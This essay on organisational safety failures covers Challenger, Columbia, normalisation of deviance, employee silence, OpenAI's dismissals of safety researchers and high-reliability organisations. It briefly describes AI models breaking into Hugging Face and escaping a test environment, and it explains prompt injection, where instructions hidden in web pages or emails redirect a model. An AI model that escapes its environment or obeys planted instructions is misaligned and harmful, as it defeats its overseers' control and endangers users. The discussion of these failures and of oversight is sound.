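On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites joined a telephone conference because forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing properly. They wanted a decision before midnight, when costly launch preparations were due to begin in Florida, so they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together.

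The engineers recommended against launching. They had too few tests to know how the rings would behave below 12°C. NASA's managers found errors in the charts, some of which contradicted the engineers' own argument, and challenged the engineers more harshly than usual. Thiokol's representatives then left the call to confer in private. Their senior managers overruled the engineers and returned with a recommendation to launch.

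Nobody at the other two sites knew that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had expected NASA to call off the launch. Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

Barkett and colleagues see this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to prove that it wasn't. In Vaughan's subtler account, NASA had always demanded rigorous numerical evidence from anyone who presented an engineering case. This demand protected crews when someone argued for flying, but it endangered them when engineers wanted to stop a flight in untested conditions, because those engineers could offer little more than observations and expert judgement.

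After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared the launch temperature with the joint damage for every previous flight and found a clear link between cold and damage. The engineers told investigators they had lacked the evidence to convince NASA, but they had the data and had never made the comparison.

The conflict between engineers and managers was also less clear-cut than the hearings suggested. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the commission summoned only the seven who had opposed the launch. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the joints rather than a catastrophe.

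### Why NASA's safety regulators missed it

NASA had several bodies whose job was to catch such errors. Vaughan studied these bodies in 1990 and traced their failure to their relationship with NASA. Safety staff inside the agency depended on it for their jobs and budgets. An outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, was more independent but inspected only occasionally. It relied on NASA's engineers to tell it which problems were serious, and the engineers had classified the O-rings as acceptable.

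Vaughan calls the wider problem structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary structure of an organisation keeps people from understanding what happens elsewhere in it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before each flight, NASA held a series of reviews at which outsiders to each team tried to find faults in its analysis. The lowest-level review could involve thick packs of charts and a day of argument. Vaughan found that the boosters' presentation at the top review took only two pages and ten minutes, and left out the contradictory data. The senior reviewers knew about the erosion but had little basis for questioning the team's judgement of it.

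Allinson finds this account too forgiving. He points out, partly from Vaughan's evidence, that NASA's leaders cut spending on safety staff and testing, and disregarded a 1984 warning from the advisory panel that the shuttle was not yet ready for routine operation. They had also chosen Thiokol's booster design, although it ranked last of four for engineering. He considers these choices irresponsible and thinks that calling the result a "mistake" hides who made them. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, made a similar complaint, "You make us sound like puppets," when he read Vaughan's draft.

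The criticism is strongest against NASA's leaders, who knew they were trading safety work for money, even if they didn't expect anyone to die. Vaughan agrees that powerful people's political bargains created the conditions for the disaster. Her evidence that people made honest mistakes is strongest for the engineers and middle managers who worked under those bargains. The incentive view and the normalisation view could therefore both be right about Challenger, at different levels of the organisation.

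### Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Sedlar and colleagues note that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA first treated the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but months before the disaster it downgraded it to an "action item".

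The parallels continued while Columbia was in orbit. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that engineers wanted images of the wing, but management turned down their request. A few days after the disaster, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, held up a piece of foam and dismissed the idea that foam was a likely cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan observes that Dittemore's predecessor might have used the same words about O-ring erosion.

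Columbia is in one respect better evidence for Vaughan's theory than Challenger, because she built the theory to fit Challenger and published it before the Columbia accident. But both accidents involved the same agency and the same type of spacecraft, so Columbia doesn't show that other organisations behave this way.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested experimentally whether surviving a danger makes people bolder. Case histories can't establish this because so much else changes at the same time. In the first experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped safety steps under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, survived a problem by luck or failed. Participants rated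 the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and much lower when it failed.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to operate an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to keep driving in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose to keep driving more often.

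Some extra confidence might be reasonable, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is smaller than people feared. But Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made the situation feel safer without necessarily lowering participants' estimates of the probability of failure. This suggests that people became used to the danger without learning anything new about it. However, the experiments involved individuals making imaginary choices, whereas NASA's engineers argued over real data for years.

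How people react to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. In later work with Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), the two researchers found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and tend to be more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association for workplace health, describes the research as "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming. Even so, the later experiments suggest that an organisation could change this reaction by changing how it reports near misses.

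Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues also counted the anomalies that shuttle teams reported, and found that the number fell in the years before each disaster. The researchers thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, which would fit Vaughan's theory. But reports would also fall if engineers fixed the problems, so the count alone is weak evidence.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, railways, refineries and fire services. In 2021, Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on the normalisation of deviance or risk, and narrowed 147 results to 33 studies of safety in high-risk industries. The examples are mostly small, everyday shortcuts. Some anaesthetists disconnect monitors before the patient has fully woken, to free the operating theatre sooner. Some train drivers pass so many caution signals on a normal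 journey that they stop giving them much attention.

The review identified seven recurring themes, including pressure to produce, leadership, workplace culture and a lack of bad consequences. Eight of the nine studies of energy and process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, discussed people becoming used to risk, but only three of the 14 healthcare studies did.

Barkett and colleagues overstate the strength of the review when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. Sedlar and colleagues searched for studies that already used the concept, so they were unlikely to find research on an organisation where it didn't apply. Of the 33 studies, 21 relied on secondary data and seven others were case studies. One researcher did all the coding, and Sedlar and colleagues describe their model as "preliminary and untested". The review is better evidence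 that safety researchers in many industries find the idea useful than that the process commonly leads to disaster.

### The same mechanisms at AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now at work in companies that build advanced AI.

| Mechanism | In earlier disasters | At AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
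|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA had promised Congress frequent, economical flights. | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like delays. |
| False assurance | Each safe return made O-ring erosion look less dangerous. | Developers treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence that their methods will work on more capable models. |
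| Structural secrecy | Senior reviewers at NASA saw only a short summary of the booster team's debates. | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, or may not influence them. |
| Eroded independence | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety rules, and outsiders fall further behind them in expertise. |

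Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are more exposed than NASA or Boeing because all four mechanisms operate in them at once. NASA had mature procedures, and Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old. The evidence for this comparison is limited, consisting largely of public documents, earlier research and statements by employees who resigned, with nothing like the internal records that Vaughan used.

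The security researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier applied the idea to a narrower problem, prompt injection, which Willison discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI model that reads the text may follow them. Companies know that models can't reliably resist such attacks, but many let models act on untrusted text anyway. Rehberger argues that companies become less careful and drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. This case resembles the O-rings case more closely than the broad comparison does, because it involves a known flaw and repeated exposure without a disaster.

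AI also lacks the kind of standard that NASA's engineers departed from. The shuttle's designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, so erosion was clearly a deviation. Barkett and colleagues argue that because AI has few established standards, whatever the industry does becomes the standard, and practices that would otherwise look deviant pass as normal. They may be right, but the lack of standards also makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can call almost any practice deviant by imagining a stricter rule.

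AI developers also talk about catastrophe far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues concede this, but argue that awareness won't prevent normalisation if the organisation's structure stays the same. They admit that this argument is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

The theory is also limited to dangers that give warnings. It can explain why overseers would discount a series of minor incidents, but not why they would neglect a catastrophe with no precursors. Kroll and colleagues, who also apply Perrow and Vaughan to AI, reject questions about catastrophe from hypothetical future systems. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of people, organisations and technology in real systems, and that speculation about future AI draws attention away from that risk. But the shuttle's engineers had to judge conditions they had never tested, and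 an overseer who considers only what existing systems have done will be unprepared for a system that can do much more.

### Patterns that appear only afterwards

The main objection to the theory is that researchers chose their cases because they ended in disaster. Investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find warnings that somebody explained away. Vaughan showed how hindsight misled the presidential commission, which asked NASA for the booster charts and so didn't notice that "acceptable risk" appeared on charts for other parts too. This is also a problem for her theory, because NASA accepted known risks in many components that never destroyed a shuttle.

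Researchers can't tell whether normalisation predicts disaster without knowing how common it is in organisations that stay safe. Suppose that 1 percent of organisations have a disaster, and that 90 percent of those had come to treat warnings as normal. If 80 percent of the safe organisations had done the same, finding the pattern in an organisation would raise its estimated risk only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If only 10 percent of the safe ones had, the estimate would rise to about 8 percent. Studies of disasters can help estimate the 90 percent figure, but they don't measure how often safe organisations show the pattern.

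Vaughan later made a long study of American air traffic control, an organisation that mostly gets things right. The author note to Vaughan (2024) calls it her "negative case". This is the right kind of comparison, but one successful organisation can't show how common normalisation is among safe ones.

Barkett and colleagues accept much of the objection. They chose their cases for the quality of the records, and they acknowledge that the full evidence for normalisation exists only after the failure it predicts. Weaker rules at an AI company could mean that its standards are slipping, or that it has learned which precautions are unnecessary. They propose a test that doesn't require a disaster. If a company is learning, its safety rules should change after new safety information emerges, and its danger thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If it is normalising deviance, its rules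 should loosen after competitors' moves, and clauses that let it match its rivals should become more entrenched.

A researcher could test this by collecting every version of each company's safety framework, classifying each change as stricter or looser, and comparing the dates of the changes with those of rival releases, safety incidents and new research. Suppose a company stops requiring a safety test. The change would look like learning if the company had just published experiments showing that the test detected nothing useful, but like normalisation if a rival had just released a stronger model and no new evidence had appeared. Barkett and colleagues proposed this comparison, which they call a "partial discriminator", but did not carry it out.

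Dates alone will often be ambiguous, because a rival's release is a competitive event but can also supply safety information as millions of people start using a model with similar abilities. Companies revise their rules infrequently, so a few badly classified changes could alter the result. The researcher would do better to have people classify the changes without knowing their dates, so that their expectations couldn't influence the coding.

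The proposed test could separate learning from yielding to competition, but even with better coding it couldn't separate Vaughan's sincere managers from the amoral calculators she rejected. An amoral calculator would also loosen the rules after a rival's move, knowing that this made the product more dangerous. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence of what the company's staff privately believed when they changed the rules.

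## The view that insiders worry but stay quiet

Official records preserve what people said, so they are a poor guide to what people thought but kept to themselves. Some management researchers and psychologists have interviewed employees in confidence and staged emergencies in laboratories, and they have found that people often notice a problem and don't mention it. Many people in an organisation could therefore worry privately about a rare catastrophe while the organisation does nothing to prevent it. In that case, its overseers would already take the danger seriously, so training them to take it more seriously would achieve little.

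### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems. They wanted to explain why most employees stay quiet, rather than why one timid person does.

*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the theory, traces the silence to managers. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and many assume that staff are self-interested, that senior people know best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They seldom ask for employees' views and react badly to unwelcome news. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers then hear no objections and may take the silence for consensus.

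Employees can also exaggerate the danger of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon after misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may conclude the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads whether or not it is true.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. The table lists the consequences they feared or expected, and many people mentioned more than one.

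| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | A woman in sales and trading did not complain about sexual harassment. |
| A damaged relationship | 27.5% | An engineer did not want to offend a partner who gave him useful information. |
| No effect | 25% | An employee of a Japanese conglomerate thought a comment was unlikely to change anything. |
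| Retaliation | 22.5% | A chemist believed managers took "mental notes" and held them against people. |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | An office-supply worker did not want a predecessor who was about to retire to look bad. |

These answers help explain why a self-interested overseer might not file a written warning. The overseer would face colleagues' irritation long before any disaster made the warning useful. The answers also suggest that much of the silence would continue even if the law protected whistleblowers, since no law can stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer.

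The 85 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a safety engineer would withhold a warning about deaths. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up. Most of their examples were everyday matters, such as pay or a colleague who wasn't doing much work, and a single occasion was enough for an interviewee to be counted. People may try harder when lives are at stake. But a warning about a disaster that has never happened is harder to support with evidence, so the person who gives it is more likely to get a reputation for complaining.

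### The smoke-filled room

Of the 34 interviewees who had stayed silent, 26 gave some reason to think that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. In other groups, each member privately doubts a course of action but wrongly believes that the others do not, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

The best-known demonstration of how such silence can arise is an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. They ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke, which by then was thick enough to obscure vision.

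Among students who waited alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When a student waited with two actors who ignored it, only 10 percent did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students, none of them actors, and somebody reported the smoke in three of the groups. If each student had acted as he would have alone, somebody should have reported it in about 98 percent of groups, because the chance of all three failing to do so would have been 0.25³, or under 2 percent.

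Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while he checked how the others were reacting, and that each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. In interviews afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. If they described their thoughts accurately, other people's silence had removed their fear within a few minutes, so they had none to hide. Pluralistic ignorance in an organisation could likewise start with people keeping quiet about their worries and end with them worrying too little.

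Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, applied the experiment to his own field in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave the building when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. Yudkowsky argued that no comparable signal would precede AI with general human abilities, and that researchers would keep waiting until it was socially acceptable to worry, even as the evidence accumulated.

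The argument doesn't establish that AI researchers were privately worried in 2017. Many may have looked calm because they thought the danger was decades away. Events in 2026 also fit his prediction imperfectly. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models started a heated debate in Silicon Valley about whether to slow AI development. Within a few months, employees of the leading companies were publicly posting their estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone. The break-in may have worked somewhat like a fire alarm, although it didn't produce agreement about the danger.

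### Directors who keep their doubts private

Students who had never met and spent six minutes in a room are a poor model of an oversight committee. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for the same bias among experienced people with a duty to speak. They surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, at more than 200 medium-sized American public companies.

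James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that when a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to keep their doubts about its strategy to themselves if the other directors weren't voicing any. Each director's silence made the others more likely to stay silent, and the company persisted with the strategy. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that nobody wants to be the first to speak, so a group can continue with practices that every member may have concerns about.

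Friendship between directors made the problem smaller. This is surprising because people often blame bad group decisions on close-knit members not wanting to upset one another. Benoît Monin, a psychologist who studies pluralistic ignorance, accepted that social ties can encourage or discourage doubt, and said researchers had not yet worked out when each happens. A board of independent strangers is less likely to share management's outlook, but may also be less willing to disagree aloud.

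Westphal recommends appointing a devil's advocate, or having members write anonymous objections for the leader to read out. Either could help people who don't know that others share their doubts, but would do little for most of the silent employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, who already believed their colleagues agreed with them and needed a boss who would listen.

The survey is evidence that directors misjudge one another, but it concerns poor business performance, which shows up in published accounts and so might prompt doubts. A board that oversees a technology with a clean safety record has no such prompt, so its members may have fewer private doubts to reveal.

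### Warnings that a group hears and loses

A group can miss a warning even when nobody is afraid to give it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every student had all the evidence, 83 percent of groups chose that candidate.

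In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the evidence so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Together, the four still had all the information they needed, but each began with a misleading picture. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Members talked mostly about what they all already knew and seldom brought up facts that only one of them had.

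Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups met face to face or communicated by computer.

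These experiments have right answers, and the researchers designed them so that first impressions would mislead. A real committee doesn't know whether its lone dissenter knows something the others don't or has made a mistake. Even so, a hidden profile is likely when the subject is a rare catastrophe. One engineer may have seen an odd test result, another may know the test environment was faulty, and a third may know that the next model will be much more capable. None of these facts would be alarming without the others.

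Groups also lose warnings when they turn several opinions into one number. Suppose ten reviewers estimate the chance that a new system will cause a disaster. Nine say 0.1 percent and one says 20 percent. Company policy is to delay a release if the risk is above 1 percent.

The mean of the ten estimates is 2.1 percent, so the company delays. The median, or middle estimate, is 0.1 percent, so it goes ahead. Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability into odds (20 percent is 1 to 4, and 0.1 percent is 1 to 999), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability. This gives about 0.17 percent, so the company again goes ahead. The reviewers' estimates are the same under all three methods, so whoever chose the method made the decision, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about a case like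 this.

The table shows how these results change in two cases. In the first, the nine reviewers all relied on the same test report, so the company counts them as one opinion. In the second, the worried reviewer doesn't want to seem alarmist and says 1 percent instead of 20.

| Method | Ten separate opinions | The nine count as one | The worried reviewer says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1% | 10% | 0.19% |
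| Median | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 1.6% | 0.13% |

The mean makes sense if one of the ten reviewers understands the danger and nobody can tell which one. The risk then has a one-in-ten chance of being 20 percent and a nine-in-ten chance of being 0.1 percent, which averages 2.1 percent. The median keeps a crank or a typing error from distorting the company's estimate, but it ignores any minority, however well informed. The geometric mean of odds is a compromise, but a single reviewer who puts the risk at zero forces the result to zero.

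The other two columns matter more than the choice of formula. All three methods call for a delay if the nine share their evidence, but none does if the worried reviewer reports a lower estimate than they believe. A company would do better to ask why one reviewer disagrees so sharply before it combines the estimates. If that reviewer had read logs that the others hadn't seen, the nine should revise their estimates.

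### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world's economies and is supposed to warn governments of trouble, but it gave little warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a 2011 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007 to find out why.

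The evaluators blamed groupthink among the Fund's economists, who mostly had similar training and outlooks and thought a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely. They also found that staff censored themselves. Some felt they could not be very critical of the policies of the governments with the largest stakes in the Fund, and several senior staff believed expressing strongly contrarian views could ruin a career.

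In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, did speak up, warning a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. The evaluators found that his warning had little influence on the Fund's monitoring. Rajan held one of the Fund's most senior posts and spoke in public, so neither low rank nor silence explains why his warning had so little effect.

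The evaluation only partly supports this view, because it found groupthink as well as self-censorship, and these are different failures. An economist who sincerely thought a crisis unlikely had no doubts to hide, and would have expressed the same confidence in an anonymous questionnaire as in the official reports. The staff also gave their accounts after the crisis, when it was more comfortable to remember having doubts than to admit having had none. The evaluators' interviews can establish that both failures occurred, but they can hardly establish how much each contributed.

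### OpenAI's exit agreements

Organisations can also discourage criticism by contract. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, had refused to sign, expecting to give up equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

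The chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

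The agreements are good evidence that OpenAI gave people a strong financial reason to keep quiet. They don't show how many had something to say, since an employee who thought the company was safe would also have signed to keep the equity. The four anonymous signatures are more direct evidence that some worried people did not feel free to speak under their own names, but four people are too few to represent the whole company.

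### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By September 2026, some OpenAI employees felt freer to speak. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes, warned about companies racing to build AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quoted these posts on 2 October, the day after it was first reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

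OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. It did not specify what information they had mishandled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which drew on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, the company also did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and told staff in a memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

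The three published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

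According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Wang said that in her case the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said it had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it.

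Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Retaliation is plausible because the three had criticised the company in public a few weeks earlier. But other employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking just as freely that month, so public criticism alone doesn't explain why OpenAI picked these three. An employer can also have a sound reason to dismiss someone whose opinions it dislikes. A company that tests dangerous models needs rules about who may share details of them, even with a trusted evaluator.

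The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on who is right. In Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion, colleagues became more cautious because of what they believed had happened. The three wrote that internal and external accounts of their dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI gave a general reason and withheld the details, as privacy or legal advice may have required, so employees could not tell which conduct would get them fired. A cautious employee would then tell outside evaluators less.

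The letter also raised a more specific fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. The company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it announced four. It evidently didn't abandon outside assessment, but this doesn't show whether employees now speak to the assessors as openly as Korbak did to METR.

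### AI employees who speak up

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

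The two companies disputed that they were complacent. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to allow more security work.

Journalists' unnamed sources are usually people who want a story told, and two dozen of them can't establish what most employees think. Still, these sources described a debate, so people were voicing their worries inside the companies. Their complaint was about whether executives took those worries seriously. That is closer to a sense of futility than to a fear of speaking up, though it can lead to silence later if people decide arguing is pointless.

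*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. The survey came from Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, which benefits from striking headlines. The question also covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy, so not all of the 82 percent were holding back a worry about safety. Even if the figure is right, it is no higher than the 85 percent that Milliken and colleagues found among people in ordinary office jobs. A more useful survey would ask staff at AI companies and at banks or drug makers the same questions about serious dangers, and would be run by an organization with no commercial interest in the results.

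Sceptics of this view can point to the many AI insiders who speak out. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned soon afterwards and criticised the company's culture in *The Atlantic*, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose job is to make its models behave as intended, wrote publicly while still in the job that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Few nuclear engineers or bank supervisors have said such things about their own employers.

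This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies enforce general silence about catastrophe, but weaker evidence about silence over flaws in particular tests, which matters most to an overseer. Saying a week before a release that a particular test could not have caught a particular danger criticises a colleague and holds up a product, while saying that AI might kill everyone does neither. The topic that interviewees in Milliken's study most often avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, and an evaluator who doubts a test usually has to criticise the person who designed it. Someone could write frankly about extinction in public and still not raise such a doubt in a meeting.

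Reviewers may also stay silent in such a meeting because they have checked the evidence and found it convincing. Others may withhold details because a published account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. That risk justifies keeping the details from the public, but seldom from a board or an evaluator whom the company has authorised to receive them.

To find out why its reviewers stay quiet, a company could have an outsider anonymously collect each reviewer's private estimate of the risk before a release meeting, then compare the estimates with what people said in the meeting. If the private estimates were much higher than the public ones, the reviewers had been hiding their concern; if they were just as low, the quiet reviewers were confident, rightly or wrongly. The method would work only if reviewers trusted the anonymity. It would also miss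 anyone whose doubts had already faded because everybody else seemed calm, as happened to the students in the smoke.

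## The view that well-run organisations can prevent rare disasters

Research on normalisation and silence mostly starts from organisations that failed. In the 1980s, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that seemed bound to fail but hardly ever did. As Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts, La Porte, a former Marine pilot, arranged for the team to do fieldwork aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. The school they founded holds that organisations neglect rare disasters because of how people run them, and that better management can correct this.

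*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes three organisations that were far more reliable than theory predicted, which was the puzzle behind the Berkeley group's research. The group had studied aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the power grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three had to operate without failure, using technology that was hazardous, complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected such conditions to produce "normal accidents".

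*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, describes the school's aim as finding changes in organisation and behaviour that make accidents less likely and less severe. The school doesn't claim that good management can prevent every accident.

### What carrier crews and air traffic controllers do

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) noted in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that, according to earlier studies, most organisations of this kind would fail spectacularly at some point. Aircraft carriers seemed especially unlikely to be safe. Their crews were young and largely inexperienced, and half the officers left each year.

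Rochlin and colleagues found that the crew divided the work among small teams in a coordinated network, because nobody on the ship could know every task that kept the aircraft flying safely. Several people listened on the same channels and spoke up if they heard a mistake. The researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked day to day, because the ship had a steep formal hierarchy and they had expected people to work strictly by the rules. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flying without asking a superior, and the Navy doesn't punish a sailor who does so in good faith but turns out to be wrong.

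Air traffic controllers also work differently under pressure. In quiet hours they follow procedures and rank. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather behind the busiest controller, watch the screen for conflicts and offer suggestions, and the supervisor joins them as another observer. Once the rush is over, everyone goes back to the ordinary hierarchy.

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised such practices as five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The table gives an example of each from aircraft carriers.

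| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Treating small failures as warnings | A seaman on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases ashore until the crew found it, and commended the seaman the next day. |
| Distrusting simple explanations | Several people separately confirm the setting of the arresting gear, which has to match the weight of each landing aircraft. |
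| Watching the work itself | Experienced pilots stand beside the deck and grade every landing. |
| Preparing to recover from mistakes | Pilots go to full power as they touch down, so that they can take off again if the hook misses the cable. |
| Deferring to expertise | In an emergency, officers follow whoever knows the equipment best, whatever that person's rank. |

These habits address both failures of oversight. The seaman had good reason to keep quiet about the tool, and the commendation showed the rest of the crew that speaking up was the better choice. Constant attention to small failures also keeps people from getting used to them as easily.

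### How the model organisations have fared

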